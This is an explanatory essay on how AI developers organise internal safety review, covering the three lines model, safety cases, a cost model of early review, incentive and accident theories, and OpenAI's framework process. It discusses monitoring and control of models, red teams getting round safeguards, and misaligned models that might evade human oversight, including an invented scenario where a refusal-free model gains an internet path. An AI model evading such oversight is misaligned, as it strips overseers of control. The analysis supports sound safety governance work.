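# Internal safety review at AI developers: how it is organised and whether it prevents harm

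## What internal safety review is and what it is meant to prevent

In an internal safety review, people inside a company examine a planned decision and can recommend or require that the company change, delay or stop it. At an AI developer, the decision might be to begin training a model, give it a new tool, let staff use it, or sell access to it. The reviewers may be a committee, a risk department or a safety team. Their work matters most at the developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, because those developers expect such systems could do great harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers severe harms that include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The risks it lists are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss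 of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Review is preventive when it takes place before the company trains a model further, uses it or releases it. Remediation means detecting, containing and repairing a failure after it has begun. OpenAI's framework also describes remediation. Reports of possible incidents come from automated monitors, employees, users or the press. Staff judge how severe the incident is, and response teams contain it and try to find and fix its root cause. Developers need remediation because no review catches everything. It is much less clear how much harm preventive review stops that remediation would have come too late to prevent.

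An internal safety review is a judgment about what the evidence, including test results, means for a developer's plan. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, 2026) describes the usual testing methods. Evaluators give a model harmful requests and record whether it refuses, and "red teams" try to get round its safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions or repeated questions. Developers now run such tests throughout development, mostly in-house. OpenAI treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use, and bases its verdict on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

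Monitoring takes place while a system is running, so even a quick response comes after the model has acted. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert points to a serious breach, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

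### Why separate approvals are not enough

Many teams at a large developer make safety-relevant decisions at the same time. Cross-cutting review considers how those decisions combine, whereas ordinary review considers each one separately.

Suppose a developer is training a model to find security flaws in software. The training team changes the reward, the score that the model learns to raise. The model used to collect partial credit and give up early, but now it earns credit only for finishing a task, by any method. The team tests the new version with all its safeguards on, finds that it still refuses dangerous requests, and approves the change. In the same week, an infrastructure team adds a store of software packages to the test environment for all the test machines to share. The store connects to the internet to fetch new packages. The team approves it because only the company's own test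 machines can use it. An evaluation team then wants to measure the most that the model can do. A model that refuses half the tasks would look less capable than it is, so the team turns the refusals off because it believes the environment is sealed.

Each choice is reasonable. The evaluation team is even following good practice: METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, finds that seven of twelve developers intend to test in ways that do not understate what a model can do. Put together, though, the three choices produce a persistent model with no refusals and a path to the internet. The training team took for granted that the safeguards would be on. The evaluation team took for granted that the environment had no way out, and the infrastructure team that nothing on the test machines would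 attack the store. By the end of the week all three assumptions are false, and no team has made an error that a review of its own decision would have found. (The story is invented, but OpenAI did remove potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems in 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.)

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, points out that a risk can also be missed because nobody is responsible for it, or because two teams each assume that the other is handling it. He thinks it plausible that such gaps contributed to some recorded AI incidents, but acknowledges that no public data show whether they did.

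A company also cannot review every combination of changes, because twenty changes in a week make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples. Cross-cutting reviewers have to guess which combinations to review, and they can guess wrong.

### The points at which review can act

Before training begins, reviewers can still alter the design. For example, a developer could change its training methods to limit what a model can contribute to weapons, or managers could weigh the risk of an architecture that performs better but obscures the model's reasoning (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). During training, reviewers can halt a run or set conditions for continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a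 model through rewards.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. It is easy to overlook because the company has launched nothing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, and says that governance of this use appears to be absent. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects definitions that differ on who may have access. Meta counts only models available exclusively to its own personnel, while other writers allow for a few outside experts. The paper's 2026 revision notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been in use inside their companies before the public had them. A review timed to the release date would have come after that use began.

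Review before release is the stage outsiders know best. A fifth point for review comes after a change, because a developer can undo the grounds for an earlier approval by adding a tool, loosening a safeguard or admitting a new group of users. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that when it accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. A later reviewer can check such a record against what has changed.

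Companies may group these points differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research in closed-off computing environments, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. All three changes in the invented example happen during the research stage, so a company that reviewed models only between stages would miss them.

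### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides. The first appeared in September 2023, and METR counted twelve by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set out conditions for halting a release, and eight set out conditions for halting development.

Nine also used capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The framework ties its thresholds to the stages of review. If a model reaches High, the company does not deploy it until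 safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model still in development reaches the next level, "Critical", the company requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

A threshold gives reviewers a fixed point to argue from, which helps when a launch date is near. But it measures a model's ability, and two of the three changes in the invented example leave that ability unchanged. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) raised a related objection to the early frameworks, chiefly Anthropic's first: a catastrophe might come from several models together, from one model embedded in a larger system, or from a long chain of contributing causes. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) add that weak access controls, poor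 oversight and flawed safety processes can all make a catastrophe more likely, and that model tests largely leave them out.

### The three lines model

Many companies outside AI, especially banks, use the three lines model to divide the work of managing risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version. The first line is the people who run an activity and remain responsible for its risks. The second line brings specialist knowledge, sets and checks risk limits, and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, whose staff are independent of management, test whether risk controls work, and report to the board of directors. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the chief risk officer, in the second line, tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit, in the third, tells it how far it can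 trust that account.

Schuett suggests that at an AI developer, the first line would be research leads and product managers, and the second would be mainly the risk and legal teams. When he wrote in 2022, internal auditors at the big technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society, and the smaller research laboratories usually had no internal auditors.

Most internal safety review is second-line work. Second-line staff can hold up a launch, but the IIA says they are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to, because they take part in management's decisions. Internal auditors keep their independence by making no such decisions, so they do not hold up launches. An auditor can tell the board that the company's process for stopping a dangerous plan does not work, and the board can then act, but this is slower than stopping the plan directly.

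Schuett lists other criticisms of the model: first-line managers have often had more reason to pursue profit than to reduce risk, the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, and when several groups share responsibility, perhaps none of them is really in charge. He thinks these objections call for implementing the model better rather than abandoning it. He may be right, but all three problems are what one would expect at a company racing its competitors.

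### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins and colleagues trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper applying the idea to AI, divides a case into an objective, an argument, the evidence for that argument, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The objective has to concern the outcome rather than the procedure. If a developer says only that it ran the best available tests, a reviewer still needs to know why passing them makes the system safe enough.

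Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work on AI safety cases overlooks this, because it presents a model as safe on the grounds that the developer looked for faults at release and found none. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with tests such as simulated bird strikes as one step among many. For the same reason, they object to writing a separate case for each part of the process, such as the first phase of training. The invented example supports their objection, since three sound arguments about three components would not have made a sound argument about the whole.

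A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence, from the start of development onwards. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

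### A prevented harm leaves no record

All these arrangements share a problem of evidence. When review succeeds, nothing happens, and nothing also happens when the plan was harmless all along.

Suppose reviewers examine 200 plans in a year and stop ten, and two of the 190 plans that go ahead cause harm. If all ten stopped plans would have caused harm, the reviewers caught ten of twelve dangerous plans. If none would have, they missed both dangerous plans and stopped ten others needlessly. The company's records would look the same in both cases, because nobody observes what would have happened without the review.

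In some cases it is easier to tell whether the reviewers were right. If they suspect a hole in a test environment and an engineer then gets out through it, the hole was real, even if no model would have found it. If executives proceed against the reviewers' recommendation and the predicted harm follows, the reviewers were right about that plan. Such cases are too few and too unusual to give a success rate.

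The three lines model is widely used in other industries, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three-quarters of respondents said their organisation followed the model. The closest evidence concerned internal audit alone. In a survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though the perceived fall may not be real. Schuett tentatively suggests that studies are lacking because randomised trials of how whole organisations are built are not feasible, and because companies apply the model too differently for easy comparison. Scandals at companies that used the model are only weak evidence against it, since those companies may have applied it badly.

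Knowledge of internal safety review therefore has to come from several imperfect kinds of evidence. Theory can identify the conditions under which early review should be worthwhile, but not whether any particular developer meets them. Company documents show what a developer has promised and who formally holds authority. Case reports can show how one failure got past the people who might have stopped it, or what one delay uncovered, but not how often either happens. Employees can describe pressures that are never documented, though those who speak publicly may not be typical of those who stay silent. Experiments are the best way to isolate cause and effect, but results from a small group or another trade may not apply to a company training a frontier model.

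## Theory: when early review pays and who has reason to resist it

A developer pays for every review, but a review prevents harm only if the plan has a serious flaw and the reviewers notice it. Early review can therefore be a waste, and simple arithmetic shows when the people who resist it are right.

### The cost condition

The calculation needs eight quantities. The values in brackets are invented, and the money is in millions of dollars.

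- p is the chance that a plan has a serious flaw (0.02).
- d is the chance that review finds the flaw, if there is one (0.5).
- H is the average harm if the reviewers miss it (45).
- R is the cost of repairing the flaw late, after the harm (5).
- r is the cost of repairing it early, before the plan goes ahead (1).
- c is the cost of the review itself (0.2).
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound plans that reviewers wrongly stop (0.1).
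- w is the cost of one false alarm, mostly in delay (2).

Without review, the expected cost of flaws is p(H + R) per plan. With review, the company always pays c. It pays r if the reviewers find a flaw, H + R if they miss one, and w if they stop a sound plan. The expected total is c + p·d·r + p(1 − d)(H + R) + (1 − p)·f·w. Review is worth its cost when this total is lower than p(H + R), which simplifies to:

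p·d·(H + R − r) > c + (1 − p)·f·w

The left side is the expected saving from the flaws that reviewers catch. The right side is the cost of holding the review and of stopping sound plans by mistake. With the invented figures, in millions of dollars, the saving is 0.02 × 0.5 × 49 = 0.49 and the cost is 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.396. Review therefore saves a net average of $94,000 per plan.

| Case (invented figures, $ million per plan) | Expected saving | Expected cost | Does review pay? |
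|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, H = 45 | 0.49 | 0.396 | Yes |
| Good monitoring cuts H to 25 | 0.29 | 0.396 | No |
| The company bears only a fifth of H | 0.13 | 0.396 | Not for the company |
| Irreversible harm, H = 1,000 | 10.04 | 0.396 | Yes, by a wide margin |

The second row is the best case for relying on remediation. If a developer can detect a failure quickly and contain it, there is less harm left for review to prevent, and the developer could reasonably review fewer plans. (Monitoring has costs of its own, which the table leaves out.)

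In the third row, the harm to the world is still $45 million, so review is still worthwhile for society as a whole, but the company counts only $9 million of that harm and skips the review. On these figures, it would have to bear about four-fifths of the harm before review paid for itself. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) repeats a comparison with fire insurance, in which insured homeowners have too little reason either to prevent fires or to fight them. By the same logic, a company that neglects review because other people bear the harm will probably neglect monitoring too. It should not be treated as a second-row case merely because it promises to fix things later.

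The same quantities also determine how likely a flaw must be before a reviewer should stop a plan. If the plan has a chance q of being flawed, stopping it saves an expected q(H + R − r) and loses an expected (1 − q)w. With the starting figures, stopping is worthwhile if q is above 2/51, or about 4 percent. For a company that bears a fifth of the harm, the threshold is 2/15, or about 13 percent. A safety team and an executive could therefore agree that a plan has an 8 percent chance of a serious flaw and still disagree about stopping it, if the team counts all of the harm and the executive counts only the company's share.

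### What irreversible harm changes

Remediation works only if a failure can be ended and mostly put right, and some of the harms that safety frameworks cover cannot be. Nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once they have spread, or bring back the people it killed. A developer may still learn through monitoring that such a harm has happened, but monitoring does little to reduce H.

When H is $1,000 million, review pays even if it finds only one in fifty serious flaws. If it still finds half of them, it pays even when only about one plan in 1,250 is flawed. Poor review of very dangerous plans can therefore be worth more than good review of ordinary ones.

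But the company's incentive to review may not grow with the harm, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If the most it could lose were $9 million, its expected saving would stay at 0.13 whether the harm was $45 million or $45 billion, so the gap between what the company gains from review and what everyone else gains is widest for the worst harms.

The risk also grows with the number of plans. If 2 percent of plans are flawed and a developer carries out 100 of them without review, the chance that at least one flawed plan goes ahead is 87 percent. Review that catches half the flaws lowers that chance only to 63 percent. If the harm is repairable, such review still reduces the damage to be repaired. If it is irreversible, one missed flaw is enough to cause it, so mediocre review mainly delays it.

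This arithmetic can settle only so much. With H at $1,000 million, a reviewer should stop any plan with more than a 0.2 percent chance of a serious flaw, and as H grows, the threshold falls towards zero. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. Someone who expects a model to speed up medical research would also count delay as a much greater loss. For the gravest harms, then, the condition turns an argument about review into one about p, H and w, and people who disagree about review are likely to disagree about those values too.

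### Rewarding what can be measured

The analysis so far treats the company as a single decision-maker. In practice its staff have managers, targets and bonuses, and these can weaken review even when the company as a whole would gain from it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker who divides attention between several tasks. The employer pays a base wage plus a commission on whatever it can measure. The worker finds an hour of effort equally hard on any task. If one task earns a commission and another earns nothing, the worker spends every hour on the first.

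Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract pays no bonus for finishing on time, even though the owner wants that too. The model assumes that people will work up to a point without a bonus and, within that limit, divide their time as the employer asks, so a flat wage gets the builder to work on both.

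It is easy to measure a release date or a score on a standard ability test, but hard to measure the disasters that careful engineers avoid. The model predicts that managers who are paid for release dates and test scores will neglect preventing disasters, for instance by giving reviewers little detail about what could go wrong. The remedy is to weaken the bonuses for speed, but few companies in a hurry to release will want to do that.

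The economists also propose dividing the jobs differently. In their model, the employer does best by giving the tasks that are hardest to monitor to one worker and the easiest to another, and offering strong bonuses only to the second. This supports having separate reviewers on flat salaries. Paying reviewers for each review they finish would encourage them to hurry, which lowers d, and paying them for each plan they stop would raise f.

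But some jobs cannot be split cleanly. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that a factory worker on piece rates may always be able to work faster by taking less care. Likewise, when a training team chooses how to reward an AI model, it decides about performance and safety at once, so the two decisions cannot be given to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also assumes that the employer wants the unmeasured work done. A company that bears only a fifth of the harm may not want it enough to change anybody's pay.

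To support their theory, the economists cite research on electronics companies. The best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's results. This fits the model, but selling components is very different from reviewing AI systems.

### Why prevention earns no credit

Under the starting figures, 20 of every 1,000 plans are flawed. Reviewers catch ten of these and also stop 98 sound plans. The company spends $200 million on reviews, $196 million on false alarms and $10 million on early repairs, for a total of $406 million. This avoids $500 million of harm and late repairs, a net saving of $94 million. But the programme looks like an expensive failure, because the $406 million and the ten missed failures are visible and the avoided losses appear in nobody's accounts.

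*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from an engineer at a car company, who described the problem in those words. The two management researchers studied more than a dozen attempts to improve how companies work, in industries from oil to telecommunications, and modelled why most such attempts fail.

In the model, output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process they use. Capability builds slowly when people spend time on maintenance, training and improvement, and wears away when they stop. A manager who is behind target can ask for more work or a better process. More work produces results at once, while a better process may take months or years. Staff under pressure first give up breaks and evenings, and when those run out, they cut the time they spend on improvement.

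The pressure raises output for a while, because people work more hours and capability has not yet had time to decay. Then the process deteriorates, breakdowns multiply, output falls behind again, and the manager applies more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this the "capability trap". The same loop can also improve the process, since fewer breakdowns leave more time for prevention, but in most of the companies they studied it made the process worse.

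Managers find the trap hard to recognise because their experience seems to prove them right. In one of the paper's illustrations, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker and demands greater effort. The workers find two hours by cutting idle time and four by quietly dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees the six extra hours, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and so overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold.

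Meanwhile, staff learn to hide problems. In all the organisations the researchers studied, engineers kept quiet about serious design faults for fear of punishment. At one company they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone hid known defects and hoped that somebody else's would come out first. Companies also promoted the people who rescued troubled projects, who then favoured others like themselves.

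At an AI developer, the loop might begin when a release falls behind schedule and managers move engineers from testing and documentation to the launch. Nothing breaks that week, but some months later there are more incidents, and the engineers who could have helped with reviews are busy responding to them.

Repenning and Sterman report that companies can succeed with planned maintenance even though its costs come before its benefits. Du Pont, the chemicals company, had its staff play a simulation of a plant to show them this delay. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at plants that adopted the programme, while they rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months of a similar programme, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

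These results are encouraging, with two reservations. The Du Pont plants were not assigned to the programme at random, so those that adopted it may already have been better managed. Pumps also fail often, so a refinery that starts with hundreds of failures a year can see the number fall and has reason to continue. A developer trying to prevent something that has never happened has no such number to watch, so it may fall into the same trap without the evidence that helped the refinery escape.

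### Reviewers who depend on the people they review

The chance that review catches a flaw is the chance that reviewers find it multiplied by the chance that they then report it. Reporting a flaw can hurt a reviewer whose promotion, budget or access to information depends on the team under review.

If reviewers who find half of all flaws pass on only three-quarters of their concerns, d drops from 0.5 to 0.375. Some of the concerns they withhold would have been false alarms, so suppose that f falls in the same proportion, to 0.075. Review then saves $367,500 per plan and costs $347,000. The gain shrinks from $94,000 to about $20,000, because holding the reviews costs just as much as before. The loss is greater if reviewers withhold the most concerns about the biggest launches, where H is probably highest.

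Reviewers can stay silent in good faith. On the starting figures, about nine in ten of the plans they stop are sound, so a reviewer who speaks up will usually delay colleagues unnecessarily and hear complaints straight away. Staying silent usually has no consequences for the reviewer, and if the plan does go wrong, several other people will have approved it too.

One answer is to have somebody else decide the reviewers' pay and promotion. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat tested a reform of this kind. Another answer follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom, who argue that employers should restrict people's other activities most tightly when their main work is hard to measure. They count collusion among the activities that bureaucracies try to restrict. A developer could apply this by barring its reviewers from holding product roles.

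Independent reviewers may find fewer flaws, though. A reviewer who works beside the engineers may find 60 percent of flaws but report only two-thirds of them. That is 40 percent of all flaws, the same share as a more distant reviewer who finds 40 percent and reports them all.

### Competition between developers

Competition raises the cost of delay. On the starting figures, review is no longer worthwhile once a false alarm costs more than about $3 million, and a developer that loses customers to a faster rival could easily lose more than that.

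Competition can lead developers to skip safety reviews even when they bear the full harm of their failures. Suppose two developers would each gain $94,000 per plan if both held reviews, but a developer that held them alone would lose $300,000 of business to the other. Compared with neither holding reviews, the one that did would be $206,000 worse off and the other $300,000 better off. Each does better by skipping review whatever the other does, so both skip it and forgo the $94,000. A rule requiring both to hold reviews would leave them both better off.

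The outcome depends on how much business a careful developer loses. If the loss were less than $94,000 per plan, each developer would hold reviews whatever its rival did. Competition can even favour review when customers can see which company is safer and leave after an accident, because the company then bears more of the harm it causes. But customers cannot easily judge the quality of an internal review, and they can see at once which model came out first.

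### Tight coupling and added safeguards

All of this assumes that more review catches more flaws. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that added safeguards work so reliably in certain kinds of system. He developed his normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) sets out the two main ideas of normal accident theory. A system has "interactive complexity" if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It is "tightly coupled" if a change in one part spreads rapidly to others. In a system with both properties, small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before operators can work out what is happening. In this theory, such accidents are called "normal" because the system's design makes them inevitable, even if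 they are rare.

Safeguards can add to a system's complexity. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, accepted that governments and businesses can always do more to prevent serious accidents, but concluded that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist.

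The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear plants might reduce security, because one cause can defeat several safeguards together, each guard may leave the work to the others, and people who feel protected take more risks. All three could happen with safety review. For example, two committees might rely on the same faulty test report, or a product team might take bigger risks because it expects the committees to catch them.

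Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that an effect follows from plausible assumptions, but not how large that effect would be at a real plant. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* points out that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

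The cost condition supports some of this caution. If a second committee, as good as the first and wholly independent of it, examined every plan the first one passed, it would save 0.245 per original plan and cost about 0.355. On these figures, only the first review is worth having, even without the problems Sagan describes.

Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" gave a more hopeful answer to Perrow. They studied American air traffic control, two aircraft carriers, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and argued that some complex, tightly coupled organisations have very few accidents. They credited shared safety goals, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and extensive backups.

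Dulac and colleagues reject much of this reply. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers observed them in peacetime, when crews could postpone flights in bad weather. People in these organisations also understood their technology almost completely. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had more than 3,000 waivers at any given time, which allowed it to fly with potential problems unresolved. A frontier AI developer, whose staff cannot fully explain how their models work, looks more like the Shuttle programme than like air traffic control.

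But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy (duplicate parts and backups). Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or disconnect its parts. And they can prepare for an accident without foreseeing every possible cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

This seems to be the most useful part of the debate for internal safety review. In the earlier invented example, a shared software store gave a model without refusals a path to the internet. A reviewer could have asked why the store needed a live connection, even without predicting what the model would do with it. Disconnecting the store would have removed the danger without adding another committee.

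Coupling also varies with the stage of development. Before training starts, reviewers can usually take another week. Once a model is acting on live systems, even an alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI's target, may come too late. Perrow's theory is therefore at least as much a problem for remediation as for early review, because complexity makes flaws hard to foresee and tight coupling leaves little time to respond to them.

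### Predictions that evidence could test

Nobody can observe p or H for a catastrophe that has not happened, but a company could measure d and f. It could plant known flaws in some plans and not in others, without telling the reviewers which, and count how many of each they stop. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test would probably overstate how well the reviewers perform. The gap between R and r can also be studied, and researchers have compared the costs of early and late repairs to software.

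Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that a larger bonus for launching on time will make the documents that reviewers receive worse. If depending on the people they review affects what reviewers report, they should report more problems when those people no longer control their pay. The incentive theories also predict that competition will shorten reviews when a rival is about to release a model. Employees' accounts of conflicts at AI companies can show that such pressures exist, but measuring their effect would require comparing these reviews with others held under less pressure.

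Repenning and Sterman's prediction is more distinctive because it concerns timing. After a company cuts prevention to meet a deadline, output should improve first and incidents should rise later. An immediate rise in incidents would let managers see the connection and easily escape the trap, while no rise at all would probably mean the prevention work was unnecessary.

Some researchers have looked for the benefits of high-reliability principles in hospitals, where errors are common enough to count. In *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026) searched for studies from 2016 to 2025 that examined both the adoption of these principles and its effects on safety. But medication errors and staff injuries are much more frequent than the disasters that concern AI developers, so success in hospitals would be only indirect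 evidence that the principles help prevent such disasters.

Normal accident theory is the hardest to test, since its supporters can attribute a long safe period to luck and its critics can attribute any accident to incompetence. Even famous cases are classified inconsistently. Perrow's 2011 article uses Fukushima to illustrate the unpredictable, cascading disasters that normal accidents produce, but the Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, a first-person text evidently by Perrow, says that neither Fukushima nor Chernobyl was a normal accident. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to classify systems by their complexity and coupling before knowing which had failed, and then check whether extra safeguards helped less in the tightly coupled ones.

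## What developers' own documents say about who reviews what

An executive who appoints the reviewers and can ignore them has a good deal of influence over what they report. Developers put some of these arrangements in writing, and OpenAI's documents are detailed enough to follow a planned model from its first test results to the board of directors. The main source is version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (April 2025), which has an appendix on who advises and who decides. The newer Frontier Governance Framework adds little. Its section on responsibility is less than a page long. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with Californian law and another for complying with the European rules, and refers readers to the older appendix for the rest. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach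 to the most serious risks.

### One model's path through OpenAI's review

OpenAI applies its safety framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks earlier reports do not address. That includes every frontier model meant for release and any major change to how people can use an existing one, such as letting customers retrain it. It also includes powerful new agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools), even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, decides whether the framework applies in doubtful cases.

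OpenAI then runs the model through a set of automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, because a skilled attacker might get round the refusals. The advisory group receives the results in a Capabilities Report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack by human experts or a laboratory study run by outsiders.

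OpenAI favours automated tests, which save time, because it now releases models more often. If these tests miss a danger, either a member of the advisory group has to be suspicious enough to ask for a closer look, or one of OpenAI's periodic deeper checks has to catch it.

If the model has reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, evidence of how well they work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Against malicious users, staff might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even under pressure, that monitors would catch misuse in time, or that only trusted customers will have access. Against a misaligned model, they might argue that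 it has no way to do damage. The report resembles a safety case, though OpenAI expects many releases to reuse existing safeguards and need little new testing.

The advisory group can now recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions. OpenAI wants any further demands to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This instruction has some support, since review is worthwhile in more cases when false alarms cause little disruption. But reviewers who worry about being disruptive may withhold concerns they should raise.

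The recommendation goes to the chief executive, or someone they designate, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

### The chief executive's advisers

The chief executive or designee also appoints the advisory group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed, so the group could recommend a release that most of its members opposed. Executives can also override the group by proceeding against its recommendation. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group has no power to "filibuster", so the chief executive does not have to wait for a recommendation.

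In the three lines model this is second-line work, and the reviewers depend heavily on the chief executive they advise. A chief executive can appoint stubborn people and keep them on to get candid advice, or appoint agreeable people to avoid it, and the two committees would look much the same from outside. Still, there is a reasonable case for the arrangement, because somebody has to answer for both the harm from a bad release and the losses from a needless delay, and advisers with a veto might think mainly about the harm. But this case is weaker for the gravest harms, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

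The board has the strongest power on paper. OpenAI promises the board's committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports. But the appendix does not require the chief executive to tell the committee about an override, or to wait for its view before a launch. If the committee learns of an override a week after release, the board can still have the model withdrawn, but the model may already have caused harm. OpenAI fully tracks a risk under the framework only if the harm would be immediate or irreversible, so a late reversal is least useful for the harms the process is meant to prevent. The committee could ask to see every disputed decision in advance, and perhaps it does.

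Outsiders would probably not learn of an override. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary, but this list does not include the advisory group's recommendation. Employees are best placed to notice an override because they can ask for a summary of the recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework, but they work for the executive who would have made the override.

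### Training and internal use

The process just described mostly follows a model towards release. In the earlier invented example, three changes in one week gave a model without refusals a path to the internet during research. Under version 2, those changes would have been handled separately. The advisory group might never have heard about the training team's new reward unless it seemed likely to push the model over a threshold. The shared software store would have come under OpenAI's security rules for High-capability models, which require staff to document, test and approve changes to systems. The evaluation team would have been following the framework's guidance on ability tests when it turned off the refusals. The advisory group's members come from across the company, but that would have helped little because they mainly review planned deployments.

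Version 2 does cover some internal use. If a model reaches High for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before using it internally on a large scale. If a model reaches High for speeding up AI research, OpenAI specifically requires stronger security. If a model reaches Critical in any tracked category, the guideline is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The Frontier Governance Framework is narrower. It covers models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get round human oversight.

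In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company had expected in 2025 to update its framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so. It instead set out new requirements in a post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Research jobs that run untrusted code now need stronger isolation. Monitoring, which had focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, must now cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

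Under the new rules, the safety, security and research staff who receive a serious alert during training are expected to pause the activity themselves. To stop a release, they would need a decision from leadership or the board.

It is unclear whether the August requirements amount to the Critical standard version 2 calls for, and no one outside OpenAI is responsible for deciding. OpenAI let some Astra work continue under its strictest controls and paused the rest. A strict reader could object that "halt further development" means halting all of it. OpenAI could answer that the evidence was preliminary and that it had now specified the safeguards.

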